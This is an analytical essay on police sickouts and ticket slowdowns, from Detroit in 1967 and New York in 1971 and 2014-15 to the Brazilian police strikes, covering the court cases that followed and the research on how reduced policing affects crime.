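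The city cancelled leave, put the remaining officers on twelve-hour shifts and sued the union for $1 million plus $50,000 for each day of the sickout. A judge issued a restraining order that evening. To expose fakers, the department also ordered officers who had called in sick to report to the police gym for medical examinations. More than 200 turned up on Saturday, when two doctors were there to examine them. Parsell climbed on a stool, told the men to line up against the wall and warned them that they might be there for two days. As they filed in, they signed a petition to recall the mayor. Parsell remembered the examinations as one of the things that "made" the union.

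On that Saturday 459 officers called in sick, compared with 60 to 75 on a normal day, so roughly one in seven of the 459 may really have been ill. In all, nearly 800 of the patrol force's 2,700 officers were off duty, including 170 whom the department had suspended for neglect of duty. The city still had enough police on the street because officers worked longer shifts and the supervisors' associations had refused to join in. The overtime cost $72,000 a day if the city paid for it in cash.

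Cavanagh threatened the officers with fines and jail, and the union's leaders, who did not want their members in prison, asked them to go back to work. Sick calls fell on Sunday. The mayor flew to Hawaii to preside over a national conference of mayors, and within hours of arriving he heard that the four o'clock shift had started calling in sick. Over a third of the patrol force stayed at home on Monday morning, when the *Detroit Free Press* ran the headline "Sick-Call Strike Collapses". Cavanagh gave his speech and flew back, convinced that the officers had timed the sickout to spoil his trip and had "laughed about it".

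The sickout stopped when the union asked and started again when Mayor Cavanagh left town, a pattern that real illness would not follow. This showed Cavanagh that the union controlled its members, though the union never had to admit it. Nichols (1975) writes in *Management and Legal Aspects of Police Strikes* that officers ignored the court injunctions and that the dispute was settled only when the union and the mayor arranged a truce.

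The city and the police reached that truce on June 20 through a citizens' committee that had earlier recommended a $10,000 salary. The police went back to work, the city suspended its lawsuit and disciplinary cases, and both sides agreed to send unresolved issues to an outside panel. On July 10 they signed a contract that included no raise but let union representatives attend disciplinary hearings and gave officers a formal grievance procedure, with appeals to arbitration.

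Two weeks later Detroit had one of the worst riots in American history, in which 43 people died. City officials now badly needed the goodwill of their police. Girardin cancelled the suspensions and the withholding of pay. In February 1968 the panel endorsed the $10,000 salary and found that the city could afford it. The city's controller, Bernard Klein, remembered offering $10,500, 26% more than officers had earned before the sickout, if the union would wait until July.

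The city granted the grievance procedure mainly because of the sickout. It had resisted the procedure for more than a year, then conceded it within three weeks, before the riot. The sickout's role in the raise is less clear. The panel existed because of the sickout, but by then its main concern was having a reliable force for the next riot. Firefighters also got a raise because Cavanagh insisted on paying them the same as police.

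### New York, 1971

New York's patrolmen had considered striking openly the year before. In May 1970 their union, the Patrolmen's Benevolent Association, called off a strike that would have kept 80% of them from work, because its leaders were still meeting Mayor John Lindsay. The city had already obtained an injunction, according to N.Z.P.A.-Reuter's *Police Call Off Strike*. Announcing a strike gives a city time to go to court before it starts, and the patrolmen did not announce their next action.

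The patrolmen's contract tied their pay to that of sergeants, and they argued that after the sergeants' latest raise the city owed each of them $100 a month for the previous 27 months, or $2,700. Untapped Cities' *The Week Without Police* (2020) describes this claim as the boiling point of officers' wider resentment over their treatment. In January 1971 the state's highest court sent the pay case back for a jury trial instead of deciding it. On the morning of January 14, thousands of patrolmen called in sick, and about 85% of all patrolmen eventually stayed out.

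Officers said they would still respond to serious crimes and emergencies, but they stopped routine patrols. Supervisors and auxiliary police filled some of the gaps, and at times only about 200 officers were on the street in a city of nearly eight million. New York still had no surge in crime and no riots like those in Boston and Montreal. Ireland also stayed calm on May 1, 1998, when 5,000 police, who are not allowed to strike, reported sick. Commanders brought in officers from training and desk jobs, and the army stood by.

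The union's president, Edward Kiernan, had advised against the sickout and warned members about penalties under the Taylor Law, but according to Levi, they ignored him. Lindsay vowed to dismiss the entire force if necessary, according to The Marshall Project's *A Short History of Police Protest* (2015). It is hard to see how he could have, because replacing Boston's much smaller force had taken months, and New York would have needed about 20,000 men. On January 19, the union's delegates voted by a two-thirds majority to end the action, as the University Daily Kansan's *News Capsules* (1971) reported from the news wire, and officers soon began returning to work.

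Kiernan and Parsell both said publicly that they had not called their members out, but Parsell was directing the Detroit sickout, while Kiernan had lost control of New York's. A mayor would have had trouble telling which kind of union leader he was facing. The difference matters because a concession to a leader who cannot get officers back to work will not end the sickout.

The patrolmen won their pay case in February 1971. Lindsay had not conceded it, and they might well have won in court without missing a day of work. Each participant paid a fine, which Levi gives as $600 and other accounts as about $417. A patrolman who collected the full $2,700 still received far more than he paid in fines. In *Kiernan v. Lindsay* (1971), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York rejected the patrolmen's claim that the penalty was unconstitutional. Members blamed Kiernan for opposing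 the sickout and for failing to prevent the fines, but he narrowly won re-election that June.

### What convinces a judge

An employer facing a sickout can ask a court to order everyone back to work, and it can also punish individuals. Getting the order is much easier than punishing individuals, because the total number of absences is good evidence of what the group is doing.

In Santa Ana, California, the police contract expired in 1987 with no new agreement. On July 9, 16 of the 18 officers on the overnight shift called in sick. Later that day 41 evening officers did the same, followed by 83 day officers the next morning. The city obtained an order that forbade officers to strike or to claim illness "when not ill". Officers who were really sick could still stay home, but the sick calls stopped.

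The union appealed. California's supreme court had ruled in 1985 that public employees could strike unless they endangered public health or safety, and the union argued that it had organised its sickout so that enough officers would always be on duty. This defence was risky because it amounted to admitting that the illnesses were organised. In *City of Santa Ana v. Santa Ana Police Benevolent Ass'n* (1989), Justice David Sills of the California Court of Appeal held that police work stoppages are illegal whether or not anyone comes to harm. He wrote that a judge who has to decide in advance whether a stoppage will endanger the public cannot foresee an earthquake or a riot. He also dismissed as "hokum" the idea that staffing was adequate because overnight officers had stayed on to cover the day shift.

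The union's president, Donald Blankenship, responded in the Los Angeles Times' *Police Work Stoppages Illegal, Court Declares* with the fair point that the city already relied on thousands of hours of police overtime every month because it would not hire enough officers. If tired officers are a danger to the public, Santa Ana had been creating that danger long before the sickout. This is a good argument for hiring more police, but it doesn't justify making the remaining officers work double shifts.

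Courts and labour boards elsewhere have also treated coordinated sick leave as a strike. AELE, which publishes legal digests for police managers, lists a 1992 decision against the police in Albuquerque. Disputes in other occupations show how evidence of coordination builds up. In August 2023, a Nevada judge refused to act against a teachers' union because there was too little evidence that a strike was coming. After mass absences closed schools, the union blamed Covid, seasonal flu and a holiday weekend, but a second judge called the idea that sickouts are not strikes "preposterous", according to The Nevada Globe's *Judge Rules Clark County Teachers Union Coordinated a Sickout Strike*. In June 2022, engineers at the railway NJ Transit called in sick at more than three times the normal rate. The company's lawyers also alleged that a union leader had urged them to stay out to put pressure on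 the contract talks. The company got a court order against strike action, according to Trains' *Judge signs order barring strike action by NJ Transit engineers*.

Sick calls are better evidence of a protest than ticket counts because a department knows its usual absence rate and there are few innocent reasons for many officers to call in sick at once. In Danvers, Massachusetts, police wrote far fewer tickets relative to warnings while wage talks were stalled. The state labour board found in 2004 that this was not enough to prove a protest, according to AELE's digest.

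### Why Atlantic City could not punish anyone

A sickout in Atlantic City, New Jersey, in 2004 is an unusually clear example of the tactic. On August 21, during contract talks, all 34 officers on the late-afternoon shift called in sick, which had never happened before. The next morning all 41 officers on the day shift called in sick, even though commanders had telephoned them and everyone they reached had promised to come in. The president of the local union said he did not condone the sickout and would not oppose an injunction. A judge granted one that day based on a sworn statement by the acting police chief, but the next shift of 39 officers still called in sick.

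The city's business administrator immediately fined all 114 officers between three and five days' pay, with no investigation and no chance to appeal. The city started deducting the money in September and gave it back a week later. When the police chief returned from medical leave, he objected that only he could discipline officers and that somebody had to investigate first. The administrator answered that an entire shift calling in sick during heated negotiations "cannot be a mere coincidence". He was obviously right about the shift, but that did not answer the chief's objection that somebody had to investigate before individual officers were punished.

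The investigation did not properly begin until November. Investigators asked officers what had been wrong with them and whether they had seen a doctor. The union's lawyer objected that the officers could not be made to give evidence against themselves. Six officers produced medical notes. The chief brought charges on December 22, and more than 100 officers sued under a state law that required him to act within 45 days of having enough information.

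In *Aristizibal v. City of Atlantic City* (2005), Judge Valerie Armstrong of the New Jersey Superior Court agreed with the officers and permanently blocked the disciplinary hearings. She thought it safe to assume that some of the 114 had good reasons to be absent, so the city was right to investigate but should have started promptly. Another judge had already refused to penalise anyone for defying the injunction or to make the union pay the city's overtime and legal costs. The city had strong evidence of a coordinated protest within a day, but it lost every attempt to punish it, mostly because of its own delays.

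New York's legal presumption against absent employees avoids much of this difficulty. Even a doctor's note may not overcome it, according to AELE's digest of a 1975 decision, *Martin v. Osterman*. The presumption probably helps explain how New York could fine thousands of patrolmen in 1971. It also increases the risk of penalizing officers who really were ill, though a legislature might reasonably accept that risk when the penalty is a few days' wages.

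A union that openly defies a court order can lose far more than its members would in fines. In 2000 a federal appeals court upheld a $45 million award against the American Airlines pilots' union, whose members had ignored an order to end a sickout. Atlantic City's third shift also ignored an order but paid nothing, so the risk depends on how hard the employer pursues the case.

Some cities decide not to go to court over a sickout. Nearly all of the 205 Anaheim officers due to work one day in January 1994 stayed out for 24 hours, and the city chose not to seek an injunction, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stopping a Recurrence of ‘Flu’*. A city that needs its officers back and still has a contract to negotiate may prefer to let a short sickout pass.

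### Atlanta, 2020

Atlanta police officers called in sick from June 17 to June 20, 2020, to protest a criminal case rather than a contract. Prosecutors had charged two officers over the killing of Rayshard Brooks, a Black man whom one of them had shot in a restaurant car park. The city did not say at the time how many officers were absent. Residents could not tell how large the protest was, because only the department knew both the number of sick calls and what was normal.

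The sickout won no prompt concession on the charges. The mayor could not have offered one, because an elected county prosecutor had filed them. In August 2022, more than two years after Atlanta's police had gone back to work, a different prosecutor concluded that the officers had acted lawfully and dropped the case.

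## The New York slowdown of 2014–15

In the winter of 2014–15, New York's police, angry about how politicians had reacted to a Black man's death, wrote hardly any tickets for several weeks. They still came to work and answered emergency calls, unlike the Atlanta officers who stayed at home over the prosecution of two colleagues. The New York unions denied organising the slowdown, and nobody ever told the city what it would have to do to end it.

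### From Garner's death to the killing of two officers

In July 2014 Daniel Pantaleo, a New York police officer, killed Eric Garner, an unarmed Black man, with a chokehold while arresting him for allegedly selling loose cigarettes. The mayor, Bill de Blasio, had won office the year before by promising to rein in the police, especially their use of "stop and frisk", stopping people on the street to question and search them. He was already at odds with the Patrolmen's Benevolent Association, the union whose members had called in sick in 1971. Its contract had expired in 2010, and its president, Patrick Lynch, spent the autumn of 2014 attacking the mayor over disability pensions and the City Council over police reform.

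On December 3 a grand jury declined to indict Pantaleo, and large protests followed. City & State's later account of de Blasio's record, *Why the mayor gives the NYPD a free ride*, reports that he said Garner "should be with us" and that he had warned his own biracial son about the police. The union then circulated a form on which officers could ask the mayor to stay away from their funerals if they died on duty. TheBlaze's *New York City Police Union Sends Stern Message to Mayor* (2014) quotes the union's complaint about a "consistent refusal to show police officers the support and respect they deserve". De Blasio replied on December 16 that the unions did not speak for ordinary officers, according to Police Magazine's *NYPD Unions and Mayor Trade Verbal Jabs* (2014).

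On December 20 a man who had written online about avenging killings by police shot Officers Wenjian Liu and Rafael Ramos dead in their patrol car in Brooklyn, then killed himself. Lynch said the blood on people's hands started "at the steps of City Hall". Officers turned their backs on de Blasio at the hospital that night, and some did so again at the two funerals, on December 27 and January 4.

### The unsigned message

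On the night of the killings, a message began to circulate among officers with instructions to send at least two units to every call and to make no arrests and issue no summonses "unless absolutely necessary". Reason's *NYPD Freakout* quotes its explanation that police had taken the same precautions in the 1970s, when officers "were ambushed and executed on a regular basis", and its claim that New York now had a "wartime" police department. A fuller version, reproduced in Butterflies and Wheels' *The memo wasn’t sent formally, maybe*, also said that the mayor's hands were "literally dripping with our blood". An officer who read it could therefore stop writing tickets out of fear, anger at de Blasio, or both.

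Several news outlets attributed the message to the Patrolmen's Benevolent Association, which denied writing it. A police spokesman said it was "unknown" whether a union had formally sent it. *Does Proactive Policing Really Increase Major Crime?* (Chalfin, Mitre-Becerril and Williams, 2021) still described the source as unresolved.

### How far enforcement fell

The *New York Post* published the first figures on December 29. The police department confirmed them two days later, as Resnikoff reported in *New York police engage in ‘virtual work stoppage’ amid rising tension* (2014). Police Commissioner William Bratton gave further figures in January, which appeared in Newsday's *Bratton acknowledges dip in NYPD arrests, citations* and the Daily Herald's *NYPD* (2015). NBC New York reported the figures for particular offences.

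| Period | Measure | Count | Change from a year earlier | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 22–27 | Arrests | – | −66% | Resnikoff |
| December 22–27 | Criminal summonses | – | −94% | Resnikoff |
| Two weeks to January 4 | Parking, traffic and criminal summonses | – | About −90% | Newsday |
| Week to January 4 | Arrests | 2,401 | About −60% | Daily Herald |
| Week to January 4 | Tickets for drinking in public | 48 | −95% | NBC New York |
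| January 5–11 | Arrests | 4,690 | −37% | Daily Herald |

Officers cut back on tickets much more than on arrests, and Bratton said most of the drop was in "self-initiated enforcement actions", or proactive policing. About a million people gathered in Times Square on New Year's Eve, but police wrote no tickets there for open alcohol, public urination or double parking, according to NBC New York. Some arraignment courts closed early for lack of cases, and the jails on Rikers Island held about 2,000 fewer people.

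A comparison with the previous year slightly exaggerates how many arrests officers chose not to make. City Hall had recently told police to give tickets instead of making arrests for most minor marijuana offences, and de Blasio said low-level marijuana arrests had fallen by more than 60% in November and December. But that policy should have increased criminal summonses, so it cannot explain a 94% fall in them.

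Enforcement recovered quickly. WNYC (2015) found that police made more arrests in the week of January 5 than in the previous two weeks combined. Parking tickets rose from 5,550 that week to 14,399 the next. Commanders ordered officers to return to normal work by January 16, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In New York, major crime complaints fell when cops took a break* (2017), and enforcement was back to its earlier level on January 18.

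### When it started, and where

Accounts of the slowdown put its length at four to seven weeks because they disagree about when it began. Sullivan and O'Keeffe dated it from December 1. Chalfin and colleagues later re-examined that study and showed from daily counts that criminal summonses across the city dipped in early December, before Liu and Ramos died, but that most of the fall came from December 22 onwards. The two teams also disagree about whether the slowdown affected crime. Over the seven weeks from December 1, criminal summonses were down by about half from the year before. The 94% figure covers only the worst days.

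The early dip was steep in some places. Police in the 50th Precinct, in the northwest Bronx, issued five criminal summonses from December 1 to 7, compared with 39 a year earlier, according to The Riverdale Press' *Local cops join city ticket slowdown* (2015). Their parking tickets fell from 277 to 167. In the week after the killings, they issued no criminal summonses or traffic tickets and only 35 parking tickets, compared with 234 parking tickets a year earlier. One precinct's weekly counts are small and could vary by chance, but a drop from 39 to five is still large.

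The slowdown also varied widely from place to place. In the precincts closest to the shooting, officers issued one criminal summons in a week, compared with 130 a year earlier, according to Mic's *The NYPD Is Trying to Threaten New York City*. At least seven precincts, including the one in Times Square, issued no summonses of any kind during New Year's week. In other neighbourhoods, Chalfin and colleagues found only a modest reduction. The areas with the steepest cuts did not have unusual crime rates or trends beforehand. The unevenness could mean that officers were deciding for themselves, or that precincts obeyed a union instruction to different degrees.

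### What the officials said

On January 5, at a press conference about the previous year's crime figures, reporters asked de Blasio and Bratton about the collapse in tickets. De Blasio called it "a few very aberrant days", although it had lasted two weeks. Bratton said he had not used the word "slowdown" because it would mean something organised, and that he wanted to check the figures precinct by precinct. He blamed the protests, the murders and the funerals for the fall in activity, and promised to deal "very forcefully" with any job action he found, according to the New York City Mayor's Office transcript, *Mayor de Blasio and Commissioner Bratton Announce 2014 Saw Fewest Murders* (2015).

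He was less cautious about the officers who had turned their backs at Liu's funeral the day before, calling their protest selfish and "effectively a labor action." A few hundred officers had done it in front of cameras, so their meaning was clear. Far more officers must have stopped writing tickets, but each of them might have had an innocent reason.

Lynch issued a denial the next day. The union, now called the Police Benevolent Association, quotes him as saying that there was "no union initiated or supported slowdown", which left open whether officers had slowed down on their own. He also said that "precautions had to be taken" after the murders and that statistics "sometimes have to take a back seat to safety", which comes close to admitting that the numbers had fallen because of those precautions. As proof that officers were working, he pointed to two who had just been shot while responding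 to a robbery at the end of their shift, though nobody had accused the police of ignoring robberies.

Bratton changed his position on January 9. He told NPR that the department was "coming out of what was a pretty widespread stoppage of certain types of activity" (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2015), and concluded that some officers had cut back on purpose. He still did not blame the unions. According to The Root's *Top Cop Says NYPD Work ‘Slowdown’ Is Over* (2015), he said he did not know the cause, that officers' motives might differ, and that he was not aware of any formal encouragement. He disciplined no one, citing the extraordinary stress of the previous month. De Blasio's spokesman said the mayor was "encouraged" by the rising numbers, and de Blasio soon said they were "moving in the right direction".

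Four days after threatening to act forcefully, Bratton confirmed that there had been a stoppage only when he announced that it was nearly over. By then he had little reason to start a dispute over it, and he might have lost. Joseph Slater, a labour law professor, told Resnikoff that officers could say they had used their discretion over tickets or had seen less suspicious behaviour.

### Protest, fear or a shortage of officers?

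On January 5, officials attributed the drop mainly to officers being busy elsewhere. The chief of department, James O'Neill, said police had worked 52,637 shifts at demonstrations since November 24. That is about 1,250 a day in a force of 35,000, or roughly 8% of the officers on duty if 15,000 work on a typical day. The demonstrations had also cost $35 million in overtime, or about $665 a shift, which suggests much of this work came on top of normal duty. Bratton himself said the department was deploying as many officers as usual. Diversion to protests may account for some of the dip in early December, when there were demonstrations nearly every day. It cannot account for a 94% fall in summonses later in the month, and the funerals took up only two days.

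Fear is a better explanation, but it does not account for the whole slowdown. Two officers had just been killed for being police, and approaching a stranger over an open beer meant taking a risk for very little benefit. Sending two cars to every call would also leave fewer free for other work. Police sources told the *Post* that safety worries were the main cause and protest against de Blasio only part of it, according to The Daily Beast's *NYPD Slashes Arrests After Cops Killed* (2014). But officers also stopped ticketing in Times Square on New Year's Eve, when they were surrounded by colleagues. They wrote far fewer parking tickets too, although ticketing a parked car usually doesn't involve confronting its owner. The 50th Precinct's figures had already dropped sharply before the ambush, so fear of another one cannot have started the decline there.

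Anger explains these facts better, and it needed little organising because everyone in the department learned of the murders on the same night. Thousands of officers could have changed their behaviour together without instructions. Many already disliked writing minor tickets, and refusing to do work they found pointless was an easy way to protest. Steve Osborne, a retired police lieutenant, wrote that most officers had never been excited about giving summonses for loitering or jaywalking, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *NYPD work slowdown winds down, but New York may be changed*. An East Harlem officer who took part said he had to "suspend [his] disbelief" to see how punishing a man with an open container would reduce crime.

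Evidence that the union organised the slowdown is weaker. What officers did almost exactly matched the instructions in the message, but its author is unknown. The Christian Science Monitor also reported that Lynch had suggested officers increase their arrests by 50% from the lowest point. If he did, he evidently thought he could influence enforcement, which is hard to reconcile with his denial that there was a slowdown. But a union leader can try to end a protest he did not start, as Kiernan did in 1971. Chalfin and colleagues call the slowdown "organized" and "coordinated", which is a stronger claim than the evidence about who was behind it supports. Most likely, many officers deliberately cut back enforcement in protest, some were also frightened, and whatever the union did contributed a little.

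### A protest without a demand

Because the unions denied that the slowdown existed, they never publicly said what would end it, which left de Blasio with no terms to meet. After meeting with him and Bratton for more than two hours on December 30, they announced "no resolution" on any issue but did not name the issues. The Police Benevolent Association's *Statement of the five police unions following a meeting* (2015), from January 7, complains that City Hall was unwilling "to fix these problems" but also proposes no fix.

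Bratton came closer than the unions to listing what officers wanted. When a reporter at the mayor's January 5 press conference asked about morale, he mentioned unsettled contracts, reduced disability pensions and officers' worries about whether the city would protect them if they were sued. He said the city was looking at many of these concerns. The police thus had their grievances aired without making any demands themselves.

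Lynch did not publish a detailed list of requests until February 4, more than two weeks after enforcement had returned to normal. In his *Statement of Patrick J. Lynch* (2015), he asked state senators to stop cities from passing their own laws on police procedure, increase the penalties for attacking officers, and provide steady funding for bullet-resistant vests. He also wanted the force restored from about 34,500 officers to its 1999 level of 41,791. De Blasio could not have granted the first two requests on his own.

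The slowdown also put surprisingly little practical pressure on the mayor. A magazine estimate repeated by The Root put the city's loss of expected revenue at more than $10 million, about 0.2% of the police department's $4.9 billion annual budget. Bratton thought the city was probably saving money, because it did not have to pay officers overtime to testify about tickets. Many of de Blasio's supporters had long wanted fewer arrests for minor offences. They objected to "broken windows" policing, which punishes small offences on the theory that this prevents serious ones, and the slowdown had effectively suspended it. Reform groups were not grateful, and Communities United for Police Reform accused the union of obstructing change, but few of their members are likely to have minded the drop in tickets.

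### What changed afterwards

The biggest gain for the police came in June 2015, when de Blasio agreed to hire nearly 1,300 more officers at a cost of at least $100 million a year. Lynch called the increase "a drop in the bucket", but Police Magazine's *NYPD Plans to Hire 1,300 Officers* (2015) calls it a "sharp shift" from de Blasio's earlier objections. Pressure from the Council speaker, Melissa Mark-Viverito, and from his own commissioner, Bratton, is a simpler explanation for the shift than the slowdown. The City Council had been asking for 1,000 more officers since the spring of 2014. De Blasio refused then, as did Bratton, who preferred to spend the money on raises, according to Police Magazine's *NYPD Commissioner, Mayor Turn Down Hiring 1,000 Officers* (2014). Bratton supported the idea by the next spring, but the Associated Press (2015) reported on May 21 that de Blasio's budget still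 had no money for it. If the slowdown changed de Blasio's mind, the change took at least four months to appear.

Pay is even harder to connect to the slowdown. A state board had declared contract talks at an impasse in May 2014, and the Police Benevolent Association announced the choice of a neutral arbitrator on November 6, a month before tickets began to fall. The mayor therefore no longer decided police pay. When a draft of the award appeared in November 2015, the union said its members were "outraged".

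Officers won some smaller changes sooner. By January 15 the City Council had proposed paying for new bullet-resistant vests, but the murder of two officers was reason enough to do that even without the slowdown. In March the union announced that Bratton had enacted changes it wanted to a "draconian disciplinary system". The union had been asking to negotiate over discipline since at least June 2014, so the slowdown may have sped up the changes, but there is no direct evidence that it did. In the spring de Blasio also offered a new disability pension plan, which the unions dismissed as inadequate.

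The strongest case for a lasting effect is that de Blasio became less willing to confront the police. City & State calls the crisis of December 2014 "the key turning point" in his approach to them. An anonymous aide to another city official told the magazine that de Blasio had taken on the police and "paid a very heavy political price". His opposition then stalled the Right to Know Act, which would require officers to tell people when they could refuse a search, in the Council despite majority support. In December 2017 he backed a compromise that civil liberties groups said he had helped to weaken.

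But de Blasio had other reasons to be careful. Before taking office he had chosen Bratton, who introduced broken windows policing to New York, and he publicly supported that approach. He had already cut back stop and frisk and wanted to use his political capital on housing and preschool. He may also have hoped to win higher office. Even if the events of December 2014 did change him, the slowdown was only one of them, along with two murders, an accusation that he had blood on his hands, and officers turning their backs on him at funerals. The same aide did say that it would be "an absolute nightmare" for a mayor if police stopped working and crime rose, which suggests the slowdown may have mattered more as a warning than for any harm it did the city at the time.

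The union lost public support, at least briefly. On January 16, the day officers were due back at normal work, Lynch was responding to low poll numbers among people outside the police. But in June, union members re-elected him in a landslide.

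## What happens to crime when police do less

The aide who warned of "an absolute nightmare" for a New York mayor was picturing a police stoppage in which crime rose. If crime doesn't rise, the city loses some revenue from fines and the mayor can wait. The strength of the threat therefore depends on how much harm people expect, and measured harm varies widely. Murders roughly doubled during some Brazilian police strikes, but nobody has shown that New York's ticket slowdowns of 1997 and 2014–15 caused more than a small rise in serious crime.

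Police disputes help researchers estimate how much crime police prevent. Ordinary comparisons between cities are misleading because cities with a lot of crime tend to hire more police, which can make it look as though police cause crime. Officers who walk out over pay leave for a reason unrelated to crime, so the change in crime afterward is better evidence of their effect.

### Eleven American strikes

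*Police Strikes and Conventional Crime* (Pfuhl, 1983) examined strikes in 11 American cities, using the counts of burglary, robbery, car theft and larceny (theft without force or a break-in) that police departments send to the FBI. Pfuhl found that strikes had no significant or systematic effect on reported crime. He also considered the length of the strike, the size of the city and the type of offence, and found very little support for the idea that police presence is essential to preventing crime.

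Cardoso and Resende (2018), in *Police and Crime*, object that Pfuhl compared crime before, during and after the strikes without properly controlling for other factors that might have affected it. The figures may also be too coarse, because departments report to the FBI monthly. If burglaries doubled during a three-day strike, the month's total would rise by only 10%, which is easy to miss. Some victims may not have bothered to report thefts to a striking police force. But these problems could hide only a fairly modest rise. If burglaries had gone up tenfold for three days, the month's total would have risen by 90%, and Pfuhl could hardly have missed that in city after city.

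### Brazil's police strikes

Brazil's constitution forbids police strikes, but *What happens when the police go on strike?* (Aziani, 2022) cites a count of at least 715 between 1997 and 2017. The military police, who despite their name are the uniformed officers who patrol the streets, staged 52 of them.

Cardoso and Resende studied 13 military police strikes from 2010 to 2014, which lasted between two and twelve days. Rough press accounts suggest that 60% to 80% of officers left the streets, and in most cases the army or the National Guard patrolled instead. For each of 3,597 municipalities, Cardoso and Resende compared the homicide rate in a strike month with its usual rate and with rates elsewhere in the same month. They also adjusted for income, inequality, imprisonment and several other factors. They chose homicide because people are much less likely to overlook a killing than a theft,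 and they took their figures from the health ministry's death records, which do not depend on striking police. A strike added 0.354 homicides per 100,000 people to a monthly average of 2.23, an increase of 16%.

That increase covers a whole month, but the average strike lasted just over four days. If all the extra killings happened on strike days, the homicide rate on those days roughly doubled.

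The 13 strikes were probably worse than most. Cardoso and Resende included only large strikes that either caused disturbances reported in the press or required federal intervention, and they note that the press treated almost all of them as calamities. Selecting strikes this way will exaggerate the harm that strikes usually do. Counting municipalities separately also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because a strike hits every town in a state at once. When Cardoso and Resende repeated the analysis with whole states, the increase remained, but the statistical evidence was weaker. Chance would produce a result that strong about 4% of the time.

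Mancha's *When the State steps down* uses daily homicide figures and a longer list of 29 military police strikes between 2000 and 2020. Homicides were 45% above average on strike days, with an uncertainty range of about 14% to 77%, and 65% above average on the second and third days of a strike. The effect is still very large, and this estimate is probably closer to that of a typical Brazilian strike.

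*Less Policing, More Violence* (Guerra 2022) compares the northeastern states of Ceará and Bahia, where police went on strike in early 2012, with neighbouring states where police stayed at work.

| | Ceará | Bahia |
|---|---|---|
| Length of strike | 6 days | 12 days |
| Fall in officers on the street | About 70% | About 30% |
| Murder | +147% | +77% |
| Robbery | +214% | +42% |
| Car robbery | +533% | +94% |
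| Theft | No clear change | −16% |
| Car theft | No clear change | No clear change |

Ceará lost a much larger share of its police, and violent crime rose much more there. During the strikes, car robbery rose more than car theft, evidently because police patrols had deterred robbers more than thieves. A robber has to confront the driver, often in a busy street where a patrol might pass, while a thief can take a parked car when nobody is looking. Victims may have reported fewer minor thefts than usual, but owners usually report a missing car, so under-reporting is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

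This helps reconcile the Brazilian results with Pfuhl's American ones. Three of Pfuhl's four offences usually involve no confrontation, and Guerra found no clear increase in thefts while robberies in Ceará tripled. The two studies' results for robbery still conflict.

Ceará's military police struck again in February 2020, after rejecting a pay offer. Police associations said about 65% of patrol officers stopped work. The federal government sent up to 2,500 soldiers, and Aziani estimates that total police presence fell by about half. The state recorded 201 homicides in the first week and 137 in the second. A forecast based on the previous five years had predicted 68 and 65, so there were about 205 more homicides than expected over the two weeks.

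Aziani estimates an increase of between 110% and 252%, depending on the forecasting method and the week. The lowest estimate from a comparison with Alagoas, another violent northeastern state where police did not strike, is reported as 76%, but that figure is a difference in logarithms. As a percentage, it is about 114%, in line with the estimates from forecasting.

Gangs did much of the killing. Mancha found that about 70% of the increase in murders in Ceará came from the deaths of people with earlier convictions for drug trafficking, robbery or illegal gun possession. Rival gangs share out territory partly because a war would bring in the police. When the police stop working, attacking becomes less risky, and each gang has to worry that the other will attack first. A city without such gangs would probably see a much smaller rise in murders.

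### Port Moresby, January 2024

Papua New Guinea had one of the worst recent cases of disorder after a police walkout. On January 10, 2024, hundreds of police officers, soldiers, prison staff and public servants left work to protest over pay, according to DW's *Papua New Guinea*. They had found large deductions in their first pay of the year, which the government blamed on an administrative glitch. People looted shops in the capital, Port Moresby, and set warehouses on fire. Sixteen people died, nine in Port Moresby and seven in Lae, the second-largest city, according to BusinessLIVE's *Papua New Guinea declares state of emergency* (2024). Prime Minister James Marape said that police "were not at work" and some people had "resorted to lawlessness".

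The riots spread to five other places the next day, including Lae. Devpolicy Blog's *January riots in PNG* (2024) reports that the violence there was smaller in scale and that police stopped it by intervening quickly. This suggests that the absence of police made the capital's riots worse, although seven people died in Lae despite the quick response. High unemployment and rising living costs had already angered people, and the pay protest itself brought crowds into the streets.

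Port Moresby also had no obvious replacement for its police at first, because soldiers had joined the protest. By January 12, troops were patrolling the capital under a state of emergency and the city was returning to normal, according to TRT World's *Papua New Guinea back to normal amid tight vigil after riots* (2024). Like the riots in Boston and Montreal, this is an extreme case and doesn't indicate how much disorder a police strike is likely to cause.

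### A nine-month slowdown in 1997

New York's police slowed down for about nine months in 1997 during a contract dispute. Chandrasekher (2016), in *The Effect of Police Slowdowns on Crime*, calls it the longest documented police slowdown in American history. Officers wrote far fewer tickets of every kind, but their arrests for serious crimes stayed the same or increased.

The slowdown mostly affected minor offences and disorder. Among serious crimes, only larceny and assault rose, and Chandrasekher describes the increases as minimal. Chalfin and colleagues call the evidence on those two offences mixed. They also note that the city had recently merged its transit and housing police into the main force and adopted broken windows policing. Both changes affected enforcement before the slowdown began, which makes it harder to know what would have happened without it.

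Chandrasekher suggests that the dispute itself limited the damage, because a union that wants a raise also wants public support. Residents may forgive officers for not writing parking tickets, but they are unlikely to support a raise for officers who let robbers go, so the officers had good reason to keep doing the work that people would miss most.

### Did crime fall in 2014–15?

People disagree about whether the later New York slowdown made the city safer. In *Evidence that curtailing proactive policing can reduce major crime*, Sullivan and O'Keeffe (2017) studied complaints of seven serious offences, from murder to car theft, in 76 police precincts. They asked whether the seven weeks from December 1 differed from the rest of the year, and whether the same weeks had differed as much a year earlier.

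After adjusting for weather, season and other influences, Sullivan and O'Keeffe found that complaints in those weeks were about 10% higher than in the rest of the year in 2013–14, but about 4% higher in 2014–15. They estimated the resulting fall at 5.5%. One version of their analysis gave a fall of roughly 100 complaints a week across the city, and other versions gave falls between 3.6% and 5.6%. They concluded that aggressive enforcement of minor laws provokes more serious crime.

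Residents might have stopped reporting crimes because the police did not seem to be working. Sullivan and O'Keeffe tested this by accounting for complaints about minor offences, which should also have fallen if people had given up on the police. With this adjustment, the estimated fall in major crime shrank to 3.6% and was barely statistically significant.

Their results are also odd because the largest fall came after the slowdown ended. In the seven weeks from January 19, when officers were again enforcing the law at their usual rate, major complaints were 7.2% lower than the previous year's pattern would predict. Sullivan and O'Keeffe treat the continued fall as part of the slowdown's effect, but the figures would be the same if crime had been low that winter for an unrelated reason.

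Chalfin and colleagues reproduced the fall, finding a drop of about 7%. They then ran the same calculation for 11 other winters without a slowdown and found a statistically significant change in major crime in six of them. A sound test should give a false alarm about one time in twenty, so 11 winters should have produced one at most. Under this method, the ordinary ups and downs of crime evidently looked like effects of policing.

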